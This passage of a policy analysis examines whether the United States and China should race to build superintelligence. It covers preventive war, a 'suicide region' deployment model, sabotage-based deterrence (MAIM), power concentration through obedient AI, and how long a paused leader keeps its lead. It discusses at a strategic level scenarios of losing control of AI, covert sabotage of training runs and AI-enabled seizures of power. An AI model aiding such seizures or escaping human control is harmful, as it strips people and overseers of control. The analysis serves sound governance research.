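Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would risk attacking a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. It is hard to imagine a country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also fear that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

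China might also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to use them better. Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts, because a government could attack to stop a breakthrough that was never going to happen. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states have not made their red lines on AI clear, and that even a gap of several months could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

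Sarah Kreps concludes that uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster race could be safer if it shortened the period in which rivals must guess at each other's abilities. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. But a race gives them reasons to hide this information, and speed without openness would leave less time to correct a mistaken fear.

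### Belief in a decisive advantage as a reason not to race

Advocates of racing usually argue that the United States must build superintelligence before China does, because it would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept the advantage for the sake of argument, but see it as a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the others, each of the others has a strong reason to use force to stop that country from building it.

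They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size needs huge data centres and a great deal of power, which are hard to conceal.
- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. But this requires a very close race, which would leave the United States without the lead that it is supposed to spend on safety.

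If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the United States gains little from racing. Security good enough to prevent the theft would make an attack more tempting. By this logic, the larger American lead of late 2026 would make an attack more likely, provided Beijing believed the lead could become decisive.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back too, compared with more than two-thirds in the earlier trust dilemma based on the running example. Their claim that countries could cooperate without much certainty depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint, and they chose these payoffs for illustration.

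A risk of war can also turn the running example into a trust dilemma. A lone racer faces a 0.2 risk of catastrophe. If racing alone also brought a risk above 0.175 of a war that destroyed everything, the combined risk would exceed 0.34, enough that each country would prefer to pause if its rival did.

The argument is strong against anyone who believes that the winner would gain a decisive advantage and that rivals know this. It is weaker against someone who expects the winner to gain a useful lead but not domination, and it does not reassure a government that is sure its rival will race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build superintelligence.

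### Preemptive deployment and the suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies this temptation at the end of a race, when two countries are close to deploying AGI. Deploying it costs *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and the first country to deploy then gains its full value, *V*, while the other gets nothing. If the AI is unsafe, each country suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

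- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*

Both lines contain the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the AI has an even chance of being safe, and that it is worth 60 if it is. A country then prefers to deploy first as long as the AI is worth more than 20. But the AI would have to be worth far more than 60 for deployment to have a positive expected value:

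| Loss to each country in a catastrophe | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | AI value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 | −25 | 70 |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 120 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 220 |

Deploying first is always better by 20, even though it is always a losing bet. Tan calls the range where this happens the "suicide region". With a loss of 100, it covers AI values from 20 to 120. A larger loss raises only the upper limit, so the region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

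Matters get worse if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. With a loss of 100, a country that puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent would rather deploy first even if the AI were worth almost nothing. Here a larger loss makes the country more eager to deploy, because it believes it is saving the world from a more careless rival. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies.

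Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that waits remains at peace as long as its rival waits too. A larger possible loss therefore does discourage a nuclear first strike. Tan's formula for the value at which such a strike becomes worthwhile is the same as the formula for the break-even value in the table. The two cases differ only because a country that waits in the AI race faces a rival that deploys.

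This is the model's most important assumption. If neither country deploys, both get zero, which is better than every payoff in the table. A country that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait as well, so these payoffs also form a trust dilemma. Tan leaves this possibility out because the analysis starts with the race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. In a RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, which Tan discusses and which starts before the race, a large enough risk can make mutual restraint stable. The suicide region is thus a good description of two governments that don't trust each other to wait, but it does not show that this distrust is unavoidable.

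Tan also assumes that holding back does nothing to reduce the danger. In the running example, holding back does reduce it, because two racing countries are twice as dangerous as one. Suppose each country suffers an extra loss of *D* in a catastrophe, on top of everything at stake. When its rival advances, a country gets 1.0 − 0.4*D* by advancing and 0.6 − 0.2*D* by pausing, so pausing is better once *D* is above 2. Once *D* is above 7, pausing is better whatever the rival does. Larger shared losses can therefore deter a race if each country's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely.

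The result also weakens if the loser is guaranteed a share of the AI's value. With a catastrophe loss of 100, a share of about 45 percent would remove the suicide region. Tan's other remedy is to make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a deposit worth twice the loss to each country. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit large enough to cover a global catastrophe, and no regulator could demand one from both the United States and China.

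Tan predicts that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise estimates of *D*. But a disaster might also make governments less confident that their AI is safe. In the model, if π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the AI value at which they would rush to deploy would double from 20 to 40. Tan points out that American and Chinese development sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. This fits the model, but it could also have happened because governments did not believe the warnings.

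### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

The winner of an AI race could dominate a nuclear power only by stopping that country from retaliating. It could try to destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a defence that almost nothing could get through. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a plausible chance of either would alarm China and Russia, whose security depends on being able to strike back.

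James Fearon thinks neither a successful disarming strike nor an effective missile defence is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Missile defence also wouldn't stop a bomb delivered by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

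Fearon also doubts that faster economic growth would change much. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Before nuclear weapons, a country that weak would have needed a powerful ally. If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other by reaching AGI first, which removes much of the reason for a preventive attack.

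Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be no better at judging what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at judging how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it could support any threat. Fearon points out that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is worth discussing, and a government would have no more reason to trust itself with the technology than to trust its rival. The specific obstacles Fearon lists seem to be better evidence about the AI that governments can plan for.

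Nuclear war could still become more likely even if who would win it doesn't change. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might be quick to fire in a crisis, or might let machines make launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Fearon also sees more danger in mutual fear during a crisis than in a planned first strike. Some of the countermeasures he describes are risky, such as missiles that take no instructions after launch, which protects them from hackers but makes them impossible to recall.

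AI could also make it harder for governments to judge their position in a crisis. They cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win. One side might not know that its rival had already broken into its command systems. Brundage also describes a possible "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that serious fighting begins before anyone can stop it. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

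### Power inside the winning state

Many advocates of racing want to protect democracy from a Chinese victory. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would stay democratic after winning. If an AI could overpower foreign armies, the few people who controlled it could also overpower everyone else in their own country.

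A leader who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, whereas an AI that simply obeys its operators would not refuse. Fearon cites work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI project could build an AI workforce loyal to one person. Katzke and Futerman therefore want any superintelligence to follow moral or constitutional principles that its operators cannot override. Deciding on those principles, and on who should choose them, takes time and public debate.

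A race rewards speed and gives governments reasons to keep their work secret, so the public and most elected officials may not know what the project can do or who controls it. Secrecy can also harm the project itself, since strict surveillance could drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work at a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in one attack. Secrecy is unreliable too, as even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

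Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons does not apply within a country, because a nuclear arsenal can deter a foreign army but citizens cannot use it against their own government. An AI lead too small to defeat China might therefore still be enough to let a government escape the checks of courts, elections and a free press.

This affects who gains from winning. In the running example, a country that advances alone gets control worth 4. If the chance that a small group would keep all of that control were above about 22 percent, everyone else in the country would be better off with a mutual pause. The leaders who make the decision might still prefer to race, especially if they expected to belong to that group.

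### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the fear of attack could prevent a race to dominance. In 2025 they described a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no country tries to gain dominance through superintelligence because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project. An article from the Lowy Institute, however, uses the suicide region to argue that deterrence cannot save countries from an AI race.

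Sabotage could start with covert operations that spoil a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, on the grounds that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They think countries would probably make such threats anyway, so they want governments to adopt measures that make the threats stabilising.

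In the running example, a country that advances alone but has to stop after sabotage gets 1.9. It ends up in the same position as under a mutual pause, except that 0.8 is subtracted instead of 0.2. If failed sabotage leaves it with the usual 3.2, the threat of sabotage under MAIM deters it only if sabotage is more than about 54 percent likely to succeed.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage would work between the United States and China. North Korea got nuclear weapons anyway, and neither Germany nor Iran could have responded with a nuclear strike.

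Critics first object that a country may not know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that mutual assured destruction has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. AI improves step by step, and a bid for dominance may look much like the next commercial model. A country could wait for certainty and act too late, or act early and attack a harmless project. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares the sabotage proposal with established conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it does not yet meet the conditions for stability.

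Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly anticipate this. They want governments to tell each other clearly how they would escalate, and to give each other some view into their data centres. These measures would help with detection, but rivals would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The measures would also make MAIM more like a verified agreement than a simple exchange of threats.

Escalation is a harder problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-driven surveillance and better cybersecurity could make covert sabotage impossible. Countries could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the balance between them dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. That might limit a conflict, but a government would still have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power over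 a training run, and its rival might doubt that it would.

Sabotage also requires a target that rivals can find. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would currently need very large data centres that satellites can easily see. They acknowledge this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power required. A rival would then have to find and disable many sites at once, some of which might also serve ordinary customers. MAIM is therefore most plausible while the most advanced training depends on a few very large facilities.

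MAIM also conflicts with normal security policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to fill a gap in its strategy by committing to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals its models or attacks its AI infrastructure. Companies and governments have good reason to want this protection, since criminals and terrorists could misuse a stolen model. But MAIM is stable only if each country can see and sabotage the other's projects. The better the United States protects its AI, the less China can rely on sabotage to stop it, and the more China has to consider missiles or a faster programme of its own.

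## The case for racing, and when it holds

Most advocates of racing accept that advanced AI is dangerous and that a close race makes it more so. They want to race anyway, because they think it would be worse if an authoritarian rival built it first.

The argument became prominent in 2024, according to Mateusz, who analysed it for the research group Convergence Analysis. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likened the contest over AI to the space race and called for fewer barriers to development.

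Advocates differ on what racing requires. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), wants democracies to deny China advanced chips, but also wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and governments to be able to block unsafe ones. Vice President JD Vance has warned against pausing at all, suggesting that if America stopped to work on safety, Americans could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes his remark as typical of the race argument.

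### Fear of a rival's victory

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make its owner militarily dominant. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the United States and its allies had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. If billions of automated researchers made a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could produce an equally one-sided war. Amodei likens a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

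The winner's political system would then matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictatorship with obedient machines in place of soldiers and police officers might never fall. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this could happen without anyone conquering the world. Several powers could each be too strong for the others to attack, while using AI to repress their own people.

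An American lead in AI might stop China from dominating other countries, but it would do less to stop China from repressing its own citizens. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang, and China did this without leading in AI. To stop such repression, the United States would have to use its lead to coerce a nuclear power, and the prospect of that coercion makes preventive war more likely.

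### Whether a lead would be decisive

The fear of coming second is most reasonable if even a short lead would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. To dominate a rival, a country might have to reach level 30 while the rival is still at level 15. That is much harder than getting one level ahead, which advocates of racing tend to assume would be enough at some level. Technological superiority also doesn't always bring control. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but still failed to get the governments it wanted there. The Gulf War ended with Saddam Hussein still in power.

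Rivals can also erase a lead by stealing the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out the most capable states, and they put AI companies at level two or three. Aschenbrenner also thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories, and he warned that a thief willing to take fewer precautions might then reach superintelligence first.

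Some knowledge spreads without theft. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, but Arbel and Tokson note that competitors learned from its release in September 2024 that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.

Computing power is harder to copy. In May 2026, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia that year and 2 percent in 2027. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads based on industrial capacity can last for decades, as with the machines that print the most advanced chips. The gap between American and Chinese models widened in the autumn of 2026, as one would expect from Anthropic's argument, but it was still a matter of months, much smaller than the gap of decades between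 the armies in the Gulf War.

If AI reached recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, a lead of months could be worth decades, because the first country to reach that stage could pull away faster than anyone could follow. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, and that models might build their successors unaided within a year or two. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country could pull away like this, because research usually brings diminishing returns and because chips and electricity would limit growth. Electricity is one of China's strengths. Aschenbrenner estimates that China built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has.

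Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem with recursive self-improvement. An advantage is decisive only if somebody still controls the AI. Very fast self-improvement would make winning most valuable, but it would also make racing most dangerous, because people would be more likely to lose control.

Anthropic concedes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Without one, there is less reason to take extreme risks to get ahead, unless the leader's advantage keeps compounding.

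### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want a lead because it would give the leading country time to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States pausing a burst of AI self-improvement for six months to make sure it could trust its systems. It could do that and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one. Once an American victory was certain, the United States could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting safety rules. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful. He argues that if falling a few months behind could leave a country behind for good, each side would be too tempted to cheat and too afraid that the other would.

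Amodei's plan depends more on slowing China down than on speeding America up. Democracies would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thinks could hold China back for a few years until it built its own. They could use that time to develop AI more carefully. He rejects a general halt because the recipe for powerful AI is simple and nobody has a way to make authoritarian countries stop. In January he allowed for a slight slowdown, provided that democracies stayed comfortably ahead, and by September he was calling for developers to pace themselves.

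Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, arguing that a closer race would weaken safety testing and regulation. It also has some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. When US government testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But that test measures how easily people can misuse a model, and is weak evidence of whether its developer could lose control of it.

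Formal models of AI races partly support this argument, since in most of them a leader with a comfortable margin has less reason to cut safety. But a lead over China does not make American companies careful if they are racing each other. Amodei wants common legal rules for that domestic race. In January he complained that US policymakers had largely rejected even simple measures, although he later welcomed an executive order that gave the government a somewhat larger role.

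A government may also prefer to use its lead to go faster. In a January 2026 memo to commanders, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. The memo described the adoption of military AI as a race and told the armed forces to build on their existing lead, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing and evaluation as "operational risks" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that this approach measures success by how quickly the military adopts AI, with little regard for whether the AI is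 reliable.

The memo concerns military uses of AI, not the training of superintelligence, and an officer in combat might reasonably choose an imperfect tool over none. But Hegseth was demanding speed when he believed America was ahead, which is the situation in which Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect a country to be able to slow down.

### Frontier models for safety research

Another argument for racing is that slower AI progress would slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to believe this. Researchers may learn little about superhuman AI by studying weaker systems, and capable AI could do some of the safety research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose.

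This argument shows that safety researchers need good models, but it doesn't show that developers should hurry from each model to the next. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models and use it for safety work before a more dangerous one arrives. Developers might also use those models for safety less than they promise. OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024, and reportedly never gave it the 20 percent of computing power it had pledged.

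Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous. The results are useful mainly to a developer that can stop if they are bad, and a developer in a race may feel that it can't. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this point from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who calls the ability to stop "capability restraint". A country that races harder therefore benefits less from the research that is supposed to make racing safe.

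Some dangers have no purely technical solution. A small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and competition could lead people to hand one decision after another to machines until they controlled little. Preventing this takes laws, institutions and agreements between states. AI might help people reach agreement, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But legislatures still need time to debate. Amodei complains that Congress may take several years to act, and that in that time AI can advance from a toy to something like a nation of geniuses. He wants Congress to hurry, but its slowness is equally a reason to give it more time.

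### Earlier benefits

AI could also do a great deal of good, and racing might bring the benefits sooner. Amodei suggests that AI could fit a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade and sustain economic growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. People who might die waiting for a cure have a strong reason to want speed. Unlike the other arguments, this one would favour hurrying even if only one country could build advanced AI.

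But delay only postpones most of these benefits, while a catastrophe could end them. Suppose the benefits would be worth the same amount every year for 50 years. A one-year delay would reduce the total by 2 percent, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing everything by about two percentage points. A person with only a few years to live would reasonably ask for a larger reduction in that risk.

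Building advanced AI sooner would not remove every obstacle to its benefits. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he proposes reforms to shorten this. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the contest with China may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country uses AI across its economy. A government could speed up both drug approval and AI adoption without racing to AGI.

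### When restraint becomes a good bet

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the advocates' prisoner's dilemma, then change its payoffs in three steps:

| What the payoffs take into account | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Plus the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Plus doubts that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
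| Plus the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Even with the payoffs in the third row, racing is never worse than restraint. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Any doubt about the rival would therefore be enough to make it race. So on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own numbers, the dangers of a race and the doubts about a decisive advantage do not make restraint the better choice.

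The fourth row raises the value of mutual restraint to 5, which turns the game into a trust dilemma. Holding back is then the better bet if the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. That threshold depends heavily on the exact payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3.1, the payoffs would rank in the same order, but a country would have to be about 91 percent confident that its rival would hold back.

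The higher payoff also requires effective deterrence or cooperation alongside restraint. Two countries that happened to go slowly at the same time would not get all of these benefits. Much of the case against racing therefore depends on whether rivals can cooperate in practice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think this is never certain.

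### Whether China is racing

In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no race to AGI yet. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many developers released their models openly. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that China's public statements, investment and concentration of resources did not support the idea that it was racing to AGI. Mateusz likewise found that AI was only one of many priorities for the Chinese Communist Party.

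In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, but he did not claim that it was already racing. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, which is a reason for caution about his prediction on China.

On May 14, 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the contest is hard to call a race because the United States and China have very different goals for AI. The same day, Anthropic described a Chinese government determined to lead. It noted that Beijing had put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that China's armed forces were using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. US prosecutors had charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion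 of servers containing advanced chips to China. Anthropic had also accused three Chinese companies of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

This is good evidence that China is competing hard, but weaker evidence of a race to AGI. A company that only wanted to sell better products would also want smuggled chips and copied models. Anthropic also has an interest here, since it competes with the companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict. It claims that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. If this is true, it removes one of the signs that there is no race, but many Chinese developers still released open models in 2026.

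Public evidence could also miss a secret programme. That evidence suggests that China is a serious competitor trying to catch up, but has not made reaching AGI first its overriding aim. An American government could reasonably prepare for China to adopt that aim, but it would be a mistake to plan as if it already had.

### Provoking the rival

A country that races may persuade its rival to do the same. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations look like aggression to the other. Each side then sees the other's new investments as evidence that the race was already real. Mateusz cites the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union answered with its own nuclear arsenal, and fears that an American crash programme to build AGI, meant to beat a Chinese one, could cause China to start one.

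Amodei thinks authoritarian countries would keep developing AI whatever democracies did, because it is so valuable. He is probably right that Chinese companies would keep building and selling it. But a government can allow that without starting a crash programme to dominate its rivals, and another country's behaviour is more likely to affect whether it starts such a programme than whether its companies build AI.

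Even a modest influence over the rival can make restraint worthwhile. In the running example, suppose the rival would certainly advance if the country did. Advancing is then worth 1.0, and pausing is worth more if there is over a 21 percent chance that the rival would pause in response. The country needs more influence if the rival might pause anyway. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of pausing even when the country advanced, the country's pause would have to raise that chance above 44 percent to be worthwhile. If the rival's decision did not depend on the country's, advancing would always be better, as in the original prisoner's dilemma.

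### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows how the arguments for and against racing fit together. Suppose racing lowers the chance that a rival will dominate by *d* percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by *c* points. Racing then pays if:

*d* × harm from domination > *c* × harm from catastrophe

In other words, domination has to be more than *c*/*d* times as bad as catastrophe. If racing lowers the chance of domination by 30 points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 10, it pays only if domination is at least one-third as bad as catastrophe. All the figures here are illustrative, and changing them can reverse the answer:

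| Assumption | Fall in chance of domination | Rise in chance of catastrophe | How bad domination must be for racing to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 points | 10 points | one-third as bad as catastrophe |
| The country spends part of its lead on safety | 25 points | 3 points | about one-eighth as bad |
| Racing adds a 5-point risk of an equally disastrous war | 30 points | 15 points | half as bad |
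| The lead is half as likely to be decisive | 15 points | 10 points | two-thirds as bad |
| Racing provokes the rival into racing too | 10 points | 20 points | twice as bad |

In the last case, racing is a mistake for anyone who thinks catastrophe is the worse outcome. At the other extreme, a lead might reduce the chance of both catastrophe and domination, because the leader used it to slow down or because the rival would have been more reckless. Racing would then be the better choice, however bad each outcome is. Aschenbrenner hopes for this case, which requires a leader that actually slows down when it needs to.

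People will also disagree about how bad domination would be. It could mean anything from a loss of influence abroad to permanent totalitarian rule, which some would consider nearly as bad as extinction. Their answer also depends on where they live. A catastrophe could kill people in Brazil as easily as people in the United States, but Brazilians might care less which of the two rivals won. Most of the world could therefore consider a race too risky even if it seemed worthwhile in Washington.

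In the running example, a country's payoff is 3 if it shares control, 1 if its rival takes all of it, and 0 in a catastrophe. Compared with sharing control, the country loses 2 under domination and 3 in a catastrophe, so domination is two-thirds as bad. If the rival advances, the country can avoid an 80 percent chance of domination by advancing too, but this raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points and takes a further 0.6 off its payoff. On these figures, advancing is better if domination is more than half as bad as catastrophe, so the country should advance.

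If the rival pauses, there is no domination to prevent, and the country gains by advancing only because it also wants the rival's half of control. If it wanted only to avoid domination, full control would be worth no more to it than the half share of 2. Advancing alone would then be worth 1.6, compared with 2.5 from a mutual pause. A purely defensive country is therefore in a trust dilemma, and with these numbers it should pause if its rival is more than about 31 percent likely to pause.

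## Holding back alone

In the running example, a country that pauses while its rival advances gets 0.6, the worst of the four payoffs. That payoff applies to a pause that lasts to the end. A country in the lead could instead stop for a while and start again before its rival catches up. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead". He contrasts it with "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even if that means falling behind. A country that burns a lead gives up much less, but it can pause only for as long as its lead allows.

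### How long a lead lasts

Gan extends the takeoff model from the race between laboratories to a race between two countries. The follower starts six months behind and never holds back. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns or copies from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so it helps less and less as the gap narrows. If the leader halts, the follower's progress slows as it catches up, so the lead lasts longer than six months.

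In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research moves at a constant speed *a*, the gap at the moment of the halt is *G*, and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month. Then:

months to catch up = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at that point. A follower that had been keeping pace six months behind then takes 12 months to catch up. It closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months, then slows down because it has less left to learn from the leader.

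The 12 months is an assumption. Gan takes it, along with the six-month lead, from the AI Futures Project, and works backward to how much the follower must depend on the leader. In the full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. A more self-reliant follower catches up sooner:

| Share of the follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Months to catch a halted leader |
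|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 7.6 |
| None | 6.0 |
| None, and the follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |

Nobody has measured this share for China. Smuggled chips, espionage and distillation suggest it is substantial, but they don't show whether an American halt would leave a year or only six months.

Carlsmith considers how long a paused leader would stay ahead of groups with less computing power. By one estimate, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, although AI that does AI research could speed up progress again. His figures are more useful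 for judging the threat from a small rogue project than from China, whose models are only months behind.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader could also keep moving at a reduced speed, *v*. In the simple version of the model, the gap then approaches (*v* − *a*)/δ. If *v* is at least *a*, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes the leader. If *v* is lower, it eventually does, unless the leader finishes first.

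With *u* at 3.9, the follower's own research accounts for only about a fifth of its initial speed, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its former pace and stay ahead. But slowing down would leave the leader much less time to react to trouble. Even if it slowed only to half its former pace, its lead would shrink toward 37 percent of its original size. If the leader then had to halt, the follower would need a little under seven months to catch up, instead of the 12 it would have needed before the slowdown.

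In the full model, the leader stays ahead as long as it puts at least 0.86 percent of its computing power into research on stronger models, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The minimum is so low partly because the follower's own research, at the same capability and date, runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full pace. Research also has diminishing returns, so a leader that cuts its research computing to a quarter still advances at half its full pace.

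Below that minimum, the lead can disappear quickly. At 0.5 percent, with a quarter of computing power going to safety research, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories with no foreign rival, the best common pace used 0.06 percent and carried a risk of about 6 percent. A country that imposed this pace on its own laboratories while a foreign rival raced would lose its lead in about 13.6 months.

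### Domestic rules that raise global risk

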